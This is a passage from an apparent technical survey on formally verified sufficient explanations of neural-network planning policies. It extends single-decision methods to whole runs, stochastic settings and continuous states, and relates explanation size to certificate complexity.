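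The result is minimal after one pass, for the same reason as for a single decision. With *m* variables and *n* actions, the algorithm makes at most *n* × *m* queries. The direct method makes at most *m* queries, but each contains *n* copies of the network. Both methods therefore encode the same total number of copies in the worst case, but the algorithm has the advantage of giving the solver only one copy at a time.

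Two refinements follow from the theorem. If an action's precondition includes a value that no earlier action supplies, *z* must fix that value, so the algorithm can skip the test. The queries for different steps are independent, so several machines can run them in parallel.

### The turnpike, step by step

Yvette's run has five actions: drive to the cash machine, withdraw cash, drive to the gate, pay, and drive to her destination. The algorithm starts with all five facts about the start state and tries to drop them in the order shown.

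| Fact tested | What the verifier finds | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | All five actions stay the same on every day of the week | 5 | Dropped |
| Sunny | Step 1 passes, but at step 2 she buys a pass if it is raining | 2 | Kept |
| No cash | With cash, she drives straight to the gate at step 1 | 1 | Kept |
| No pass | With a pass, she drives straight to the gate at step 1 | 1 | Kept |
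| At home | If she is already at the machine, she withdraws cash at step 1 | 1 | Kept |

The day takes the most queries because no action changes it, so the algorithm has to check it at every step. The weather shows why the algorithm must check later steps as well as the first. Without "sunny", the first partial state is "no cash, no pass, at home", which still explains Yvette's drive to the machine. Its progression is "no cash, no pass, at the machine", and one completion of that is a rainy state in which she buys a pass, so the algorithm puts "sunny" back. Her policy does end in an online purchase when run from the matching start state, where it is raining and she is at home with no cash and no pass.

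The trace uses 10 of a possible 25 queries. The order makes no difference here because changing any one of the four remaining facts changes the run, so every explanation has to include all four.

### The planning experiments

Selvey and colleagues tested the algorithm on Action Schema Networks with two proposition layers and three action layers. They trained each network for up to eight hours on one processor core, with a penalty that pushes many weights close to zero. They then removed the modules that no longer affected the output, which made the solver's problem smaller.

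The tests covered four planning domains. In Blocksworld, an arm restacks blocks on a table. In Gripper, a robot with two grippers carries balls between two rooms. The 3-puzzle has three sliding tiles on a two-by-two grid, and Parking involves rearranging cars along kerbs. The algorithm had a limit of three hours per problem, or four hours in Gripper, and was applied only to runs that reached the goal within 150 actions. The run counts below are calculated from the percentages the team reports.

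| Domain | Problems | Runs that reached the goal | Runs explained | Actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 2 to 10 blocks | 90 | 64 | 64 | 2 to 26 |
| Gripper, 1 to 15 balls | 15 | 15 | 14 | 3 to 41 |
| 3-puzzle | 11 | 11 | 11 | 1 to 6 |
| Parking, 2 cars and 2 to 4 kerbs | 22 | 12 | 12 | 1 to 6 |

The algorithm explained all but one of the successful runs. The team excluded ten results for numerical error, eight from Blocksworld and two from Parking, which left 91 explanations.

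The direct method handled the 3-puzzle and Parking, where the runs are short. In Gripper it handled at most four balls, for which the shortest plan has 11 actions, and it failed on the largest Blocksworld problems. On average, it was 5 to 10 times slower than the step-by-step algorithm. The difference is probably greater on long runs, since the direct method did not finish the longest ones.

Long runs take many solver calls, up to 1,442 in Gripper and 2,176 in Blocksworld. These counts are not far below the bound of *n* × *m*. A Gripper problem with 14 balls has 60 true/false propositions in the usual encoding, and its run has 41 actions, so testing each proposition separately could take 2,460 calls.

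However, the number of calls does not predict running time well. Gripper needed fewer calls than Blocksworld at the upper end but scaled worst of the four domains because each call took longer. Much of the extra time was spent breaking ties between balls. Among the problems with one to nine balls, only those with an odd number needed tie-breaking, so the running times jump up and down. In Blocksworld, all but two problems needed almost no tie-breaking.

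Queries also got harder as the search went on, because proving that no exception exists takes longer with more variables open. Exceptions become easier to find as more variables are open, but whenever the solver finds one, the algorithm puts the variable back. The search therefore stays close to the point where the remaining variables are only just sufficient, which is where the queries are hardest.

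Network size was the tighter limit. Selvey and colleagues wanted to try larger sliding puzzles and Parking problems, but they could not train sparse policies that solved them, and ordinary policies were too large for their solver. The results are from 2023, and the verifiers that now lead the competition handle much larger networks. The theorem does not depend on the solver or the type of network.

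### The effect of deletion order

A single decision has one margin between the chosen action and its closest rival. A run has one at every step, and the weakest of them is where a change is most likely to show. Selvey and colleagues therefore score each variable *x* by

the smallest value, over all steps *i*, of score(*a*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ) − (the highest score of any other action after changing *x* in *s*ᵢ).

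If this number is negative, changing *x* alone can put another action ahead at some step, whereas if it is large, no change to *x* alone comes close to doing so. The team ran the algorithm twice, once dropping the least sensitive variables first and once dropping the most sensitive first.

Except in Parking, the order of the variables had only a moderate effect on the size of the explanation or the running time. In the traffic-sign networks, by contrast, a better order shortened explanations by more than a third. Order probably matters less for runs because a longer run has more decisions that could depend on a given variable. If changing a variable by itself alters the run, no order can remove that variable from the explanation.

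Order still mattered, though. Most Gripper explanations contained a quarter of the input propositions, which the team describes as the result of the best possible choices, but those for the problems with 1, 2 and 14 balls did not.

### How many states the explanations cover

Selvey and colleagues wanted explanations that people could read, so they measured size as a share of the input. For verification, we need to know how many states in each family could occur. They did not count these states, but for Gripper we can work out the number from what the explanations contain.

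With *n* balls, the usual encoding of Gripper has 4*n* + 4 propositions. Each ball can be in either room or in either gripper, the robot can be in either room, and each gripper may be free. The typical explanation gives the location of every ball and of the robot, which takes *n* + 1 propositions, exactly a quarter of the input.

These facts determine the entire state, because if every ball is lying in a room, both grippers must be empty. With 13 balls, the explanation lists 14 propositions, a quarter of the total, and omits 42. The family contains only one possible state, the one the policy started from, whereas it would contain about 4.4 trillion if the omitted propositions could vary freely. The proof therefore adds nothing to the original run.

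Picking up a ball requires a free gripper, and no earlier action frees one, so under the definition an explanation of the run must say that the gripper is free. The reported explanations omit this, which is possible only if the solver infers it from the positions of the balls. The experiments therefore seem to have excluded some impossible states in advance, although the theorem assumes that every combination of values is a state.

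Blocksworld explanations can mislead in the same way. In one example with three blocks, the explanation specifies that block 2 is clear and stands on block 1, which is on the table. Selvey and colleagues remark that it need not mention block 3, which is obviously on the table. If so, the explanation again describes only one arrangement. With ten blocks, the usual encoding has 121 propositions, of which at most 21 can be true at once. Listing every true proposition would therefore describe a single state using at most about 17% of the input. Explanations for larger problems may still cover many arrangements, for instance when the policy ignores a tower it never has to touch, but the reported shares do not show how often that happens.

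In the 3-puzzle, explanations looked small because the input includes facts about which squares are next to each other. These facts never change, so leaving them out adds no possible states. The eleven test problems also covered every solvable, non-trivial start. Running the policy on each of them therefore already showed that it solves the puzzle whenever a solution exists, so an explanation could add nothing.

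The experiments show that the length of a run need not be an obstacle. In 2023, a general-purpose solver could handle a run of 41 actions, and the number of queries grew roughly as the bound predicts. However, the experiments do not show that explanations of such runs cover many start states. In Gripper, where we can check this most easily, they usually cover only one. Gripper is an unfavourable case because the goal involves every ball, so the position of every ball affects what the robot must do. Explanations might cover more start states for a policy that delivers one parcel in a city full of other traffic.

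The test set also left out the 26 Blocksworld problems and 10 Parking problems in which the policy did not reach the goal within 150 actions. A safety engineer would probably look at these failures first. The algorithm could explain any run caught in a loop by explaining the actions up to the end of the first pass through the loop.

Each explanation also applies to only one problem size, although a policy can be used on many. Toyer and colleagues evaluated their policies on more than 18,000 Blocksworld problems, but a proof for ten blocks does not cover eleven, because the extra block adds new inputs and actions.

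### Fixing facts along the way

At about the same time, Bassan and colleagues developed a step-by-step method for reactive systems, which they describe as the first formal treatment of the question in that setting. Their explanations can fix features of any state in the run, not only the first.

They also avoid copying the network, but for a different reason. Their algorithm starts with every feature of every state fixed and drops features from the first state, then from the second, and so on. While it works on state *i*, all the later states are still completely fixed, so if dropping a feature changes any action, it must change *a*ᵢ. The query therefore needs only one copy of the network, together with the rules that link the first *i* states.

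The team compared several methods on GridWorld, where an agent with eight input features moves around a grid. They used 931 runs and parts of runs, up to 14 steps long. The averages below cover only the runs that each method finished explaining in time.

| Aim and method | Average time | Average number of features fixed | Runs explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, one query for all steps | 304 s | 33 | 98% |
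| Each step on its own, no guarantee that the whole is minimal | 1 s | 34 | 99.9% |
| Minimal, step by step | 1 s | 18 | 99.7% |
| Smallest, one query for all steps | 405 s | 14 | 29.8% |
| Smallest, step by step | 1,396 s | 7 | 17.9% |
| Smallest, from contrastive explanations | 39 s | 7 | 99.7% |

Explaining each step on its own is fast but redundant. If an input keeps its value from one state to the next, fixing it in the first state also fixes it in the second, but a method that ignores the link between the states fixes it twice. The planning algorithm avoids this automatically, because a fact in *z* carries over to every later *z*ᵢ until an action overwrites it.

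The gap between 33 and 18 features is more surprising because both methods return minimal explanations. Most of it must come from which minimal explanation each method happens to reach. In the worst case, the single query led to an explanation with 112 features, which is every feature of every state in a 14-step run. So order can matter a great deal when an explanation may fix facts at any point, though it mattered little in most of the planning tests.

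The last method in the table looks for changes to a single state that would alter the action there. It then works backwards to check whether the earlier steps allow each change. Some changes are possible on their own, some require changes to earlier states as well, and some can never arise. The method collects the changes that can arise and computes a smallest hitting set, as for a single decision. One resulting explanation covers an eight-step run with five facts: four about the agent's location at the start and one sensor reading in the sixth state.

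Bassan and colleagues obtained similar results on a simulated wheeled robot with nine inputs and runs of six to eight steps. These networks were simple, and the team says the next step is to try larger systems.

### The smallest explanation of a planning run

The hitting-set loop for single decisions, combined with Selvey and colleagues' theorem, can also find a smallest explanation for a deterministic run with unconditional effects, without the search through earlier states. Selvey and colleagues had expected that finding smallest explanations for planning runs would need a different decomposition.

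The procedure fixes a candidate set *H* of variables to their values in *s* and tests each *z*ᵢ in order. If every test passes, *H* gives an explanation of the run. If a test fails at step *i*, the verifier returns a state *t* in which the policy's decision differs from the recorded one. The set *C* contains the variables on which *t* differs from *s*ᵢ.

No earlier action overwrote a variable in *C*, because otherwise *z*ᵢ would fix that variable and *t* would agree with *s*ᵢ on it. We can therefore make the same changes to the start state *s*. The run from the changed state takes the first *i* − 1 actions as recorded, arrives at *t*, and then takes a different action. Any explanation of the run has to rule this out by fixing at least one variable in *C*.

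We then add *C* to the collection, choose a smallest *H* that hits every set in it, and repeat. The first *H* that passes every test gives a smallest explanation of the whole run. Each round takes at most *n* queries with one copy of the network, but the number of rounds can grow exponentially in the worst case.

### Using newer methods on runs

Much of the later work focuses on single decisions. *STACHE*, for example, treats the policy as a black box and searches outward from one state for the smallest changes that would alter the action there. FAME, Boumazouza and colleagues' method, explains single outputs of much larger networks than the planning experiments could handle.

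The theorem lets such methods work on runs without changes to their proofs, because each query concerns a single decision. Binary search over variables also works on runs.

With a budget-based method such as FAME, a group of features would have to fit the budget at every step of a run, so the closest decision would usually set the limit. But a variable no longer counts against the budget once an action has overwritten it, so a policy whose early actions reset much of the state could leave many start variables open, even if its later decisions are close.

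## Chance, state constraints and unknown dynamics

The step-by-step method for runs assumes that each action sets the same variables to the same values wherever the policy takes it, that every combination of values is a possible state, and that neither the actions nor the policy involve chance. Few real systems meet all three conditions. Some of the conditions are easy to relax, but relaxing others loses some of the method's advantages.

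### Effects that depend on the state

An action has a *conditional effect* if what it changes depends on the state. For example, suppose the state has two variables, whether a lamp is plugged in and whether it is lit. The action "press" lights the lamp if it is plugged in and otherwise does nothing. A policy chooses "press" when the lamp is dark and "read" when it is lit. If the lamp starts plugged in and dark, the policy presses and then reads.

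"Dark" alone does not explain this run, because if the lamp is unplugged, the press does nothing and the policy presses again. The test still accepts "dark" if we apply the press as it worked in the recorded run. "Dark" then becomes "lit", and the policy reads in every lit state, so both steps pass.

Selvey and colleagues exclude conditional effects from their theorem because one cannot apply them to a partial state. After the press, the lamp is either plugged in and lit or unplugged and dark. These two states share no values, so the only partial state that covers both leaves both variables open. It therefore also covers a lamp that is plugged in but dark and one that is unplugged but lit, neither of which can occur at that point.

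Using this looser partial state is safe but can make explanations larger. Suppose a second policy always presses the switch, except when the lamp is lit while unplugged, when it reports a fault. The lamp starts unplugged and dark, and the policy presses twice. "Dark" explains both presses, since no run from a dark lamp reaches the fault state. The looser test rejects "dark" because the partial state at step 2 includes the fault state. It also rejects "unplugged", because the lamp might be lit at the start. The search therefore keeps both facts, and the explanation covers one state instead of two.

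The fallback that Selvey and colleagues suggest is the single query for the whole run, which follows each completion along its own path. It does not need all its copies of the network, however. A candidate fails if the policy departs from the record at any one step, so we can ask about each step *i* separately:

find states *s*′₁, …, *s*′ᵢ such that *z* ⊆ *s*′₁, each *s*′ⱼ₊₁ results from taking *a*ⱼ in *s*′ⱼ, and π(*s*′ᵢ) ≠ *a*ᵢ.

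We call this a *linked query*. It contains *i* copies of the state but only one of the network, because the earlier actions come from the record. If the policy would have departed from the record at an earlier step, the query for that step finds the exception. Conditional effects become ordinary constraints between neighbouring states. Linked queries grow with the length of the run, but the rules for a few dozen variables usually need far fewer constraints than a network does.

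### Constraints on which states are possible

As we saw, a solver may reject a good candidate because of an impossible state, such as one with a ball in two rooms at once. Let *K* be a condition that holds in every possible state. Then *z* is a sufficient explanation of *a* under *K* when

for every state *s*, if *z* ⊆ *s* and *s* satisfies *K*, then π(*s*) = *a*.

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) study this definition for single decisions in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*. They prove that every minimal explanation found without *K* contains a minimal explanation under *K*. This holds because a partial state that is sufficient without *K* is also sufficient under *K*, so deletion can start there and remove whatever *K* makes redundant.

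Constraints can also produce explanations that use different facts. In one of their examples, a classifier has three Boolean inputs and outputs 1 when at least two of them are 1. On the input (1, 1, 0), the only minimal explanation fixes the first two inputs. If the third input can be 0 only when the other two are 1, then fixing the third input alone is also sufficient.

For neural networks with binary weights, the average size of the smallest explanations fell from 7.51 features to 3.00 on census data, and from 7.01 to 4.01 on data about reoffending. Finding them also took less time.

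Yu and colleagues learned their constraints from the data, as rules such as "a husband is married". On average, the rules held for about 99% of the test data. That may be good enough for explaining a decision to a person, but in verification the remaining 1% could contain the failure. Verification requires proven constraints, such as a condition that holds at the start and that no action can break. Yu and colleagues' program can also list the rules a given explanation depends on, so a reviewer has to check only those.

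**Constraints and runs.** The obvious way to use *K* in a run is to add it to the test at every step. The resulting explanations are still correct, but Selvey and colleagues warn that they may not be minimal. Every state that the runs can reach at step *i* satisfies *K* and completes *z*ᵢ, but some states that the runs cannot reach at that step may do so too.

For example, suppose a switch in a depot locks or unlocks both doors of a van together, but on the road one door can be locked while the other is unlocked. A policy drives the van out of the depot. On the road, it stops if the doors differ and otherwise carries on. The van starts in the depot with both doors locked, drives out and carries on.

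"In the depot" is enough to explain this run, since the doors match when the van leaves. It covers two possible states, one with both doors locked and one with both unlocked. But its progression is "on the road", and *K* allows the doors to differ there. The step-by-step test therefore finds a state in which the policy stops, although no run from the depot reaches that state at step 2. The search then keeps the positions of both doors, so its explanation covers only one possible state.

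Linked queries solve this problem too. We require the start state to satisfy *K* and let the solver work out what follows, which rules out the mismatched doors. The original algorithm doesn't check a variable in later steps once an action has overwritten it. We have to drop this shortcut because, with constraints, the old value can still matter. For example, the van's starting location implies that its doors match, and they still match after it has left the depot.

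Constraints also change what counts as a good explanation. "In the depot with the left door locked" and "in the depot with the right door locked" cover the same single state, as does the longer explanation that mentions both doors. Cooper and Amgoud (2024) show in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* that ignoring constraints can produce a huge number of such redundant explanations. They compare explanations by *coverage*, the set of instances each one explains. The Gripper experiments suggest that coverage is also the right measure for verification.

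### Actions with several outcomes

If actions have random outcomes, one start state can lead to many runs, so an explanation has to determine what the policy does after each outcome. Selvey and colleagues suggest explaining the finite tree of actions that the policy can reach with non-zero probability. The root has the partial state *z* and the first action, with one branch below it for each outcome. Applying an outcome's effect gives the partial state for its branch. *z* explains the tree if the partial state at every node explains the action there. The proof for a single run applies along each path.

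With two possible outcomes per action, the tree can contain up to 1,048,575 decisions over 20 steps, instead of 20. In a world with 40 variables, deletion might then need about 42 million queries.

Different branches often lead to the same partial state. Suppose the cash machine sometimes fails, leaving the state unchanged, and Yvette's policy is to try again. The tree is infinite because the machine could fail any number of times. But after each failure the partial state is still "sunny, no cash, no pass, at the machine", and the verifier has already shown that she withdraws cash in all its completions. The retries therefore need no new queries.

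Model checkers, programs that check whether a system satisfies a property or compute how likely it is to do so, merge repeated states in a similar way. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes how the tool COOL-MC builds a model from one start state by running the policy in every state it reaches and adding only the states that the chosen action can lead to. The program Storm then computes the probability that the property holds from that start state. To extend the result to a family, we could explain the policy's decision in each state of this model. When two paths lead to the same state but fix different variables, one query about the facts they share covers both, although it may reject a candidate that two separate queries would accept.

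Even if every action is explained, a probability computed for one member of the family may not hold for the others. The chances of the outcomes must also be the same throughout the family. If the cash machine fails one time in ten, the chance of three failures in a row is 0.1%. If it fails half the time on Sundays, the chance on a Sunday is 12.5%, even though Yvette's policy ignores the day. Her explanation then has to include the day, or we have to use the worst probability in the family.

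Another way to save work is to ignore unlikely branches. Suppose each of 20 actions independently fails with probability 1%, whatever the state. Covering only the branch without failures requires explaining 20 decisions and accounts for 81.8% of the probability. Including the branches with one failure raises these figures to at most 210 decisions and 98.3%. If all the explained branches are safe, the chance of an unsafe run is at most 1.7% from any start state in the family. This may be acceptable for a delivery robot but probably not for an aircraft.

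### Policies that choose at random

Some policies give each action a probability and then sample an action. To explain such a policy, we first have to define when it makes the same decision in two states.

Selvey and colleagues propose requiring the whole probability distribution to stay the same. This would preserve every probability in a run, but it is usually too strict for a neural network. If opening a variable changes the probability of braking from 70% to 69.9%, the variable has to stay in the explanation.

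Requiring only that the most likely action stays the same is much easier to check, but it gives little information about what a random policy will do. A policy that brakes with probability 60% and accelerates with probability 40% would look safe because the check considers only braking. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) contrasts an earlier tool that follows only the most likely action with a method that follows every action whose probability is above zero. That method suits a property such as "never enters an unsafe state". However, many networks give every applicable action at least a tiny probability, so the tree includes almost everything the system could do.

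I think a tolerance is the most useful choice. Networks commonly turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes the ratio of two actions' probabilities depend only on the difference between their scores. Suppose a verifier proves that, throughout the family, none of these differences moves by more than *τ* from its recorded value. If the same actions are applicable, each probability changes by a factor of at most *e*^*τ*. Over *n* steps, the probability of any event changes by a factor of at most *e*^(*nτ*), provided the bound holds on every branch and each action's outcomes keep the same probabilities.

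With *τ* = 0.01 and 20 steps, this factor is about 1.22. If the policy crashes once in 1,000 runs from the recorded start state, it crashes at most about 1.22 times in 1,000 from any other state in the family. The condition on the scores is a set of linear inequalities, which standard verifiers can handle.

### When the start does not determine the run

A robot in a building cannot predict what its sensors will show after it turns a corner. In their 2023 work on reactive systems, Bassan and colleagues handle such cases with a *transition relation*, which lists the states that can follow a given state and action. Unlike a function that gives a single next state, the relation can list many, and it does not require their probabilities.

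Their explanation of a run has one set of variables for each state, *E*₁, …, *E*ₙ. It is sufficient when, for all states *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ,

if each *t*ᵢ₊₁ can follow *t*ᵢ after the action π(*t*ᵢ), and each *t*ᵢ agrees with the recorded *s*ᵢ on *E*ᵢ, then π(*t*ᵢ) = *a*ᵢ for every *i*.

They illustrate this with a three-input network that chooses the same action whenever the third input is 1. The third input keeps its value from one state to the next, while the other two can change freely. For a run of two steps, fixing the third input in the first state is enough, so *E*₂ is empty.

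The algorithm for minimal explanations described above reduces the sets in order, starting with *E*₁, and needs only one copy of the network per query. The query about step *i* is a kind of linked query that can use the recorded actions in its first *i* − 1 transitions, because the search has already proved that the earlier sets force them. A run of eight steps with nine inputs takes at most 72 queries.

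In Yvette's trip, the algorithm drops the day and the weather from the first state and keeps "no cash, no pass, at home", which is enough to determine that she drives to the cash machine. In the second state it keeps only "sunny", because the first set and the transition rules already determine her cash, pass and location. The later sets are empty. The explanation still has four facts, but "sunny" now describes the weather when she reaches the machine.

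Bassan and colleagues' fastest method for finding smallest explanations looks for changes that would alter an action and traces each one back through earlier states. They prove that if a minimal set of changes first alters the action at step *i* and also involves an earlier state, it involves every state in between. The search can therefore go back one step at a time and stop as soon as a change doesn't depend on changing the previous state.

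Their wheeled robot, for example, has seven distance sensors 30 degrees apart and two further inputs for the target's distance and angle. Under the robot's rules, turning leaves the target's distance unchanged, so after two turns, altering that distance in the third state also means altering it in the first two. The newest sensor reading can change alone. Other changes are impossible because each right turn reduces the scaled angle by 1/12. The angle starts no higher than 1, so it cannot be 0.9 after two right turns.

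These rules also show why the robot needs a set for each state. Each right turn shifts six of its seven readings by one place and adds a new one, so after seven right turns none of the original readings is left. If the policy's next action depends on the new readings, no set of facts about the start can explain that action.

Bassan and colleagues tested 647 runs and parts of runs from 100 robot controllers, each with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Each step in a run had a time limit of three hours. The averages cover only the runs that each method finished.

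| Aim and method | Average time | Average number of features fixed | Runs explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, one query for all steps | 1,084 s | 6 | 91.2% |
| Minimal for each step on its own | 1 s | 24 | 100% |
| Minimal, step by step | 764 s | 6 | 97.1% |
| Smallest, one query for all steps | 2,228 s | 6 | 27.1% |
| Smallest for each step on its own | 77 s | 17 | 100% |
| Smallest, step by step | 637 s | 6 | 28.8% |
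| Smallest, from contrastive explanations | 267 s | 5 | 96.8% |

Ignoring the links between states made minimal explanations four times as large. But using one copy of the network saved much less time than it did in the grid world. The grid controllers had only eight neurons in each of two hidden layers, and their inputs took a few discrete values. With larger networks and continuous inputs, even a single-copy query can be slow. In both settings, using contrastive explanations was clearly the best way to find a smallest explanation.

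The team also used SHAP and LIME, another popular heuristic tool, to select the same number of features. The selected features often failed to determine the actions, and failed more often as runs got longer.

**Extending a result to other starts.** An explanation with one set per state describes a set of runs rather than a set of start states. So testing the robot once and explaining that run does not show what the robot will do from another starting point if a new obstacle may come into view.

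Such an explanation can still be useful while the robot is moving. With the step-by-step algorithm, the sets up to *E*ᵢ guarantee the first *i* actions. A monitor can compare each new state with its set. As long as all the facts match, the next action will be the recorded one. If a fact does not match, the guarantee ends, although the policy may still take the same action.

If we need a guarantee about start states, we can leave the later sets empty and apply deletion only to *E*₁, using linked queries with the transition relation. We should first check that the complete start state is sufficient. If it is not, the verifier returns a possible run from the same start with a different action, which proves that no explanation can rely on the start state alone.

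Every guarantee of this kind depends on the transition relation including every possible transition. A missing transition can make an explanation false, while extra ones only make explanations larger. Selvey and colleagues mention learned neural network models of the environment as future work. Such a model would need a proved bound on its error, so that the relation could include every state within that bound of the prediction. Each linked query would also contain a copy of the model for every earlier step, which brings back much of the computation that the method was meant to avoid.

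### Continuous states

Speeds, angles and distances can take any value in a range. Verifiers handle such inputs well, but letting an open variable range over all its values may be too demanding, or the variable may have no natural limits. The usual solution is to consider only states near the recorded one. Huang and Marques-Silva call *z* a *distance-restricted* explanation when

for every state *s*, if *z* ⊆ *s* and the distance from *s* to the recorded state is at most *ε*, then π(*s*) = *a*.

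Distance can mean the largest change in any variable, the sum of the changes, or another standard measure. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, for example, each open input can move by up to *ε* in either direction. The explanation gives no guarantee outside this region.

The choice of radius also affects which variables the explanation contains. Huang and Marques-Silva give an example with three real inputs in which the output is 1 if 0 < *x*₁ < 2 and 4*x*₁ ≥ *x*₂ + *x*₃, and 0 otherwise. The recorded input is (1, 1, 1), and distance is the sum of the absolute changes to the inputs. Up to a radius of 0.5, no allowed change alters the output, so the explanation is empty. Between 0.5 and 2, fixing *x*₁ is enough. Beyond 2, the explanation has to fix all three inputs. An explanation may therefore be short only because the chosen radius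 is small.

A larger radius also makes the search harder. Huang and Marques-Silva explained decisions of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks with radii of 0.05 and 0.1, and the search took longer with the larger radius. If each input has a range of length 1, a radius of 0.1 covers at most a fifth of that range. Even if all five inputs are open, the guarantee covers at most about 0.03% of the input space.

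Fixing a continuous variable is a more basic problem, because a robot almost never measures exactly the same distance twice. An explanation that fixes the distance to one real number therefore covers practically no future state. For verification, the fixed variables must also be allowed to vary slightly. In the example above, if *x*₁ can vary by 0.1 either way, then *x*₂ and *x*₃ can each vary by 0.8 without changing the output. A verifier can check such a box of values as easily as it checks a family.

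In *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026) find a region without choosing a radius. They run the network on the recorded state and note which ReLUs are on. As long as this pattern stays the same, the network is linear, so a list of linear inequalities describes the states that share the pattern and get the same action. They then solve one small optimisation problem per inequality to remove the redundant ones.

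We can try this on the toy network from the discussion of verifiers, with inputs between 0 and 1. In the state (1, 1, 0), the first hidden unit is on and the second is off. The policy chooses "go" throughout the region where 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ > 1.5 and *x*₃ ≤ *x*₁, which is about 36% of the input space. The explanation *x*₁ = 1 covers only one face of the input space, which has no volume.

However, these inequalities may involve every input, and their number tends to grow with the network. A list of the region's corners may be easier to read, but with *D* inputs, even a box has 2^*D* corners. Woods and colleagues present the method without experiments. The method also stops at the edge of the linear piece, even if the policy takes the same action on the other side.

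**Ruling out one action.** *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) gives a weaker guarantee. Its tool, ViTaX, picks the features most likely to change the classification from the correct class to one dangerous alternative, such as from a stop sign to a 60 km/h sign. It then proves that changing those features by up to *ε*, with all the others fixed, cannot produce that alternative. A sufficient explanation instead selects the features to hold fixed.

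This could be useful for a policy with one disastrous action, such as accelerating towards a pedestrian. But the proof does not exclude a third action, so we cannot work out the next state and continue along the run.

Small differences at the start can grow when actions add to a variable instead of overwriting it. If a vehicle's speed is uncertain by 0.1 metres per second, its position after 20 seconds is uncertain by 2 metres, even if we know exactly where it started. The verifier has to prove the later decisions for this wider range of positions. To keep the range within half a metre, we would have to limit the uncertainty in speed to 0.025 metres per second. The explanation of a longer run therefore covers fewer starting states, even if it leaves the same variables open.

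## When small explanations exist

The complete state is always enough to explain the policy's decision. Whether a smaller set of variables is also enough depends on the policy and the state, not on how good the verifier is.

### Certificate complexity

Complexity theorists ask the same question about functions in general. They call a set of inputs that determines a function's value a *certificate*. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *The Query Complexity of Certification*, define two measures, which for a policy are:

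*C*(π, *s*) = the number of variables in a smallest explanation of π(*s*)
*C*(π) = the largest value of *C*(π, *s*) over all states *s*

*C*(π) is the *certificate complexity* of the policy. *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions* (2022) defines it for functions with any set of outputs, not just two, so it also applies to a policy with many actions. *C*(π) is the explanation size needed in the worst state, so it can be large even if most states have small explanations. *On (Simple) Decision Tree Rank* (2022) also defines the average and minimum size needed across all states.

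A few runs of the policy can show that an explanation has to be large. If changing a group of variables alters the action, every explanation must fix at least one variable in that group. So if there are five such groups with no variable in common, every explanation must fix at least five variables. The largest number of such non-overlapping groups is the policy's *block sensitivity* in that state. *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity*, by Buhrman and de Wolf, surveys this and several related measures.

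A small explanation may exist and still be hard to find. *Certification with an NP Oracle* (2022) shows that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a certificate whose size is bounded by any fixed function of the certificate complexity.

### Parity, majority and "at least one"

Three policies each take *m* Boolean variables, where *m* is odd, and output either "go" or "wait". The first outputs "go" if an odd number of variables are true, the second if more than half are, and the third if at least one is. When every variable is true, all three output "go", but their smallest explanations differ greatly in size.

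| The policy goes if | Variables in a smallest explanation | With *m* = 39 | States covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| An odd number are true (parity) | *m* | 39 | 1 |
| More than half are true (majority) | (*m* + 1)/2 | 20 | 524,288 |
| At least one is true (disjunction) | 1 | 1 | About 275 billion |

Under parity, changing any single variable changes the action, so an explanation must fix every variable in every state. Under majority with 39 variables, fixing 20 as true determines the action, but fixing only 19 does not, because the other 20 might all be false. Although an explanation of 20 variables fixes only about half of them, the family of states it covers is about a millionth of all states. In the state where all 39 variables are true, block sensitivity gives a lower bound of only 1, because a group needs at least 20 variables to change the action and 39 variables cannot contain two separate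 groups of that size.

The disjunction has one state with no small explanation. When all 39 variables are false, the policy waits, and an explanation of this must fix every variable, because any variable left open might be true. More generally, *A Query-Optimal Algorithm for Finding Counterfactuals* (2022) uses the fact that explanations of two different actions always share a variable. They must also give some shared variable different values, or a single state could match both explanations and get two actions. Each variable alone can explain "go", so an explanation of "wait" must include every variable.

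The average size of the smallest explanation over all states can be a poor guide to its size in the states that usually occur. Suppose a machine stops if any of 39 warning lights is on. One lit light is enough to explain why the machine stops, but explaining why it carries on takes all 39. Averaged over all combinations of lights, the smallest explanation has almost exactly one variable, but in normal operation every light is off and the smallest explanation has 39. This matters for safety because many policies have this form.

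### What keeps explanations small

An explanation can be small even if the policy uses every variable. Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel to one of 32 rooms. Five Boolean variables encode the room, and another 32 record whether each door is open. The robot goes if the door of the destination room is open and otherwise waits. All 37 variables matter in some state, but in any one state six are enough to determine the action: five for the room and one for its door. The other 31 can take any value, so the explanation covers about 2.1 billion states.

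*Hob-VL* (2026), a benchmark for logical reasoning about pictures, has 3,030 questions based on functions of ten Boolean inputs. Every input affects the output in at least one case, yet the smallest certificates for these questions fix from three to ten inputs.

The delivery policy has small explanations because it can be carried out by checking a few variables, with the values found so far determining which variable to check next. As *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (2021) describes, if such a procedure never checks more than *k* variables, the ones it checks in a given state form a certificate of at most *k* variables.

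Something close to the converse is also true. Suppose a policy has two actions, and every state has an explanation with at most *k* variables. We look up the variables in one explanation of "go". Every explanation of "wait" shares a variable with that explanation, so each explanation of "wait" now has at most *k* − 1 variables left to look up. We then take another explanation of "go" that agrees with the values found so far and repeat. After at most *k* rounds of at most *k* lookups, we know the action. If *k* is 3, nine lookups are enough, however many variables the state has.

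A network trained on a complicated task is therefore unlikely to have small explanations in every state. But verification requires them only in the states from which the policy will start.

Knowing an upper limit *k* on *C*(π) would also make explanations easy to test. If a candidate has an exception, that exception has an explanation with at most *k* variables, so at least one in 2ᵏ of the candidate's completions is an exception. With *k* = 10, a test of 10,000 random completions would miss every exception with a probability of less than 1 in 10,000. But nobody knows this limit for a trained network, so a proof still requires a verifier.

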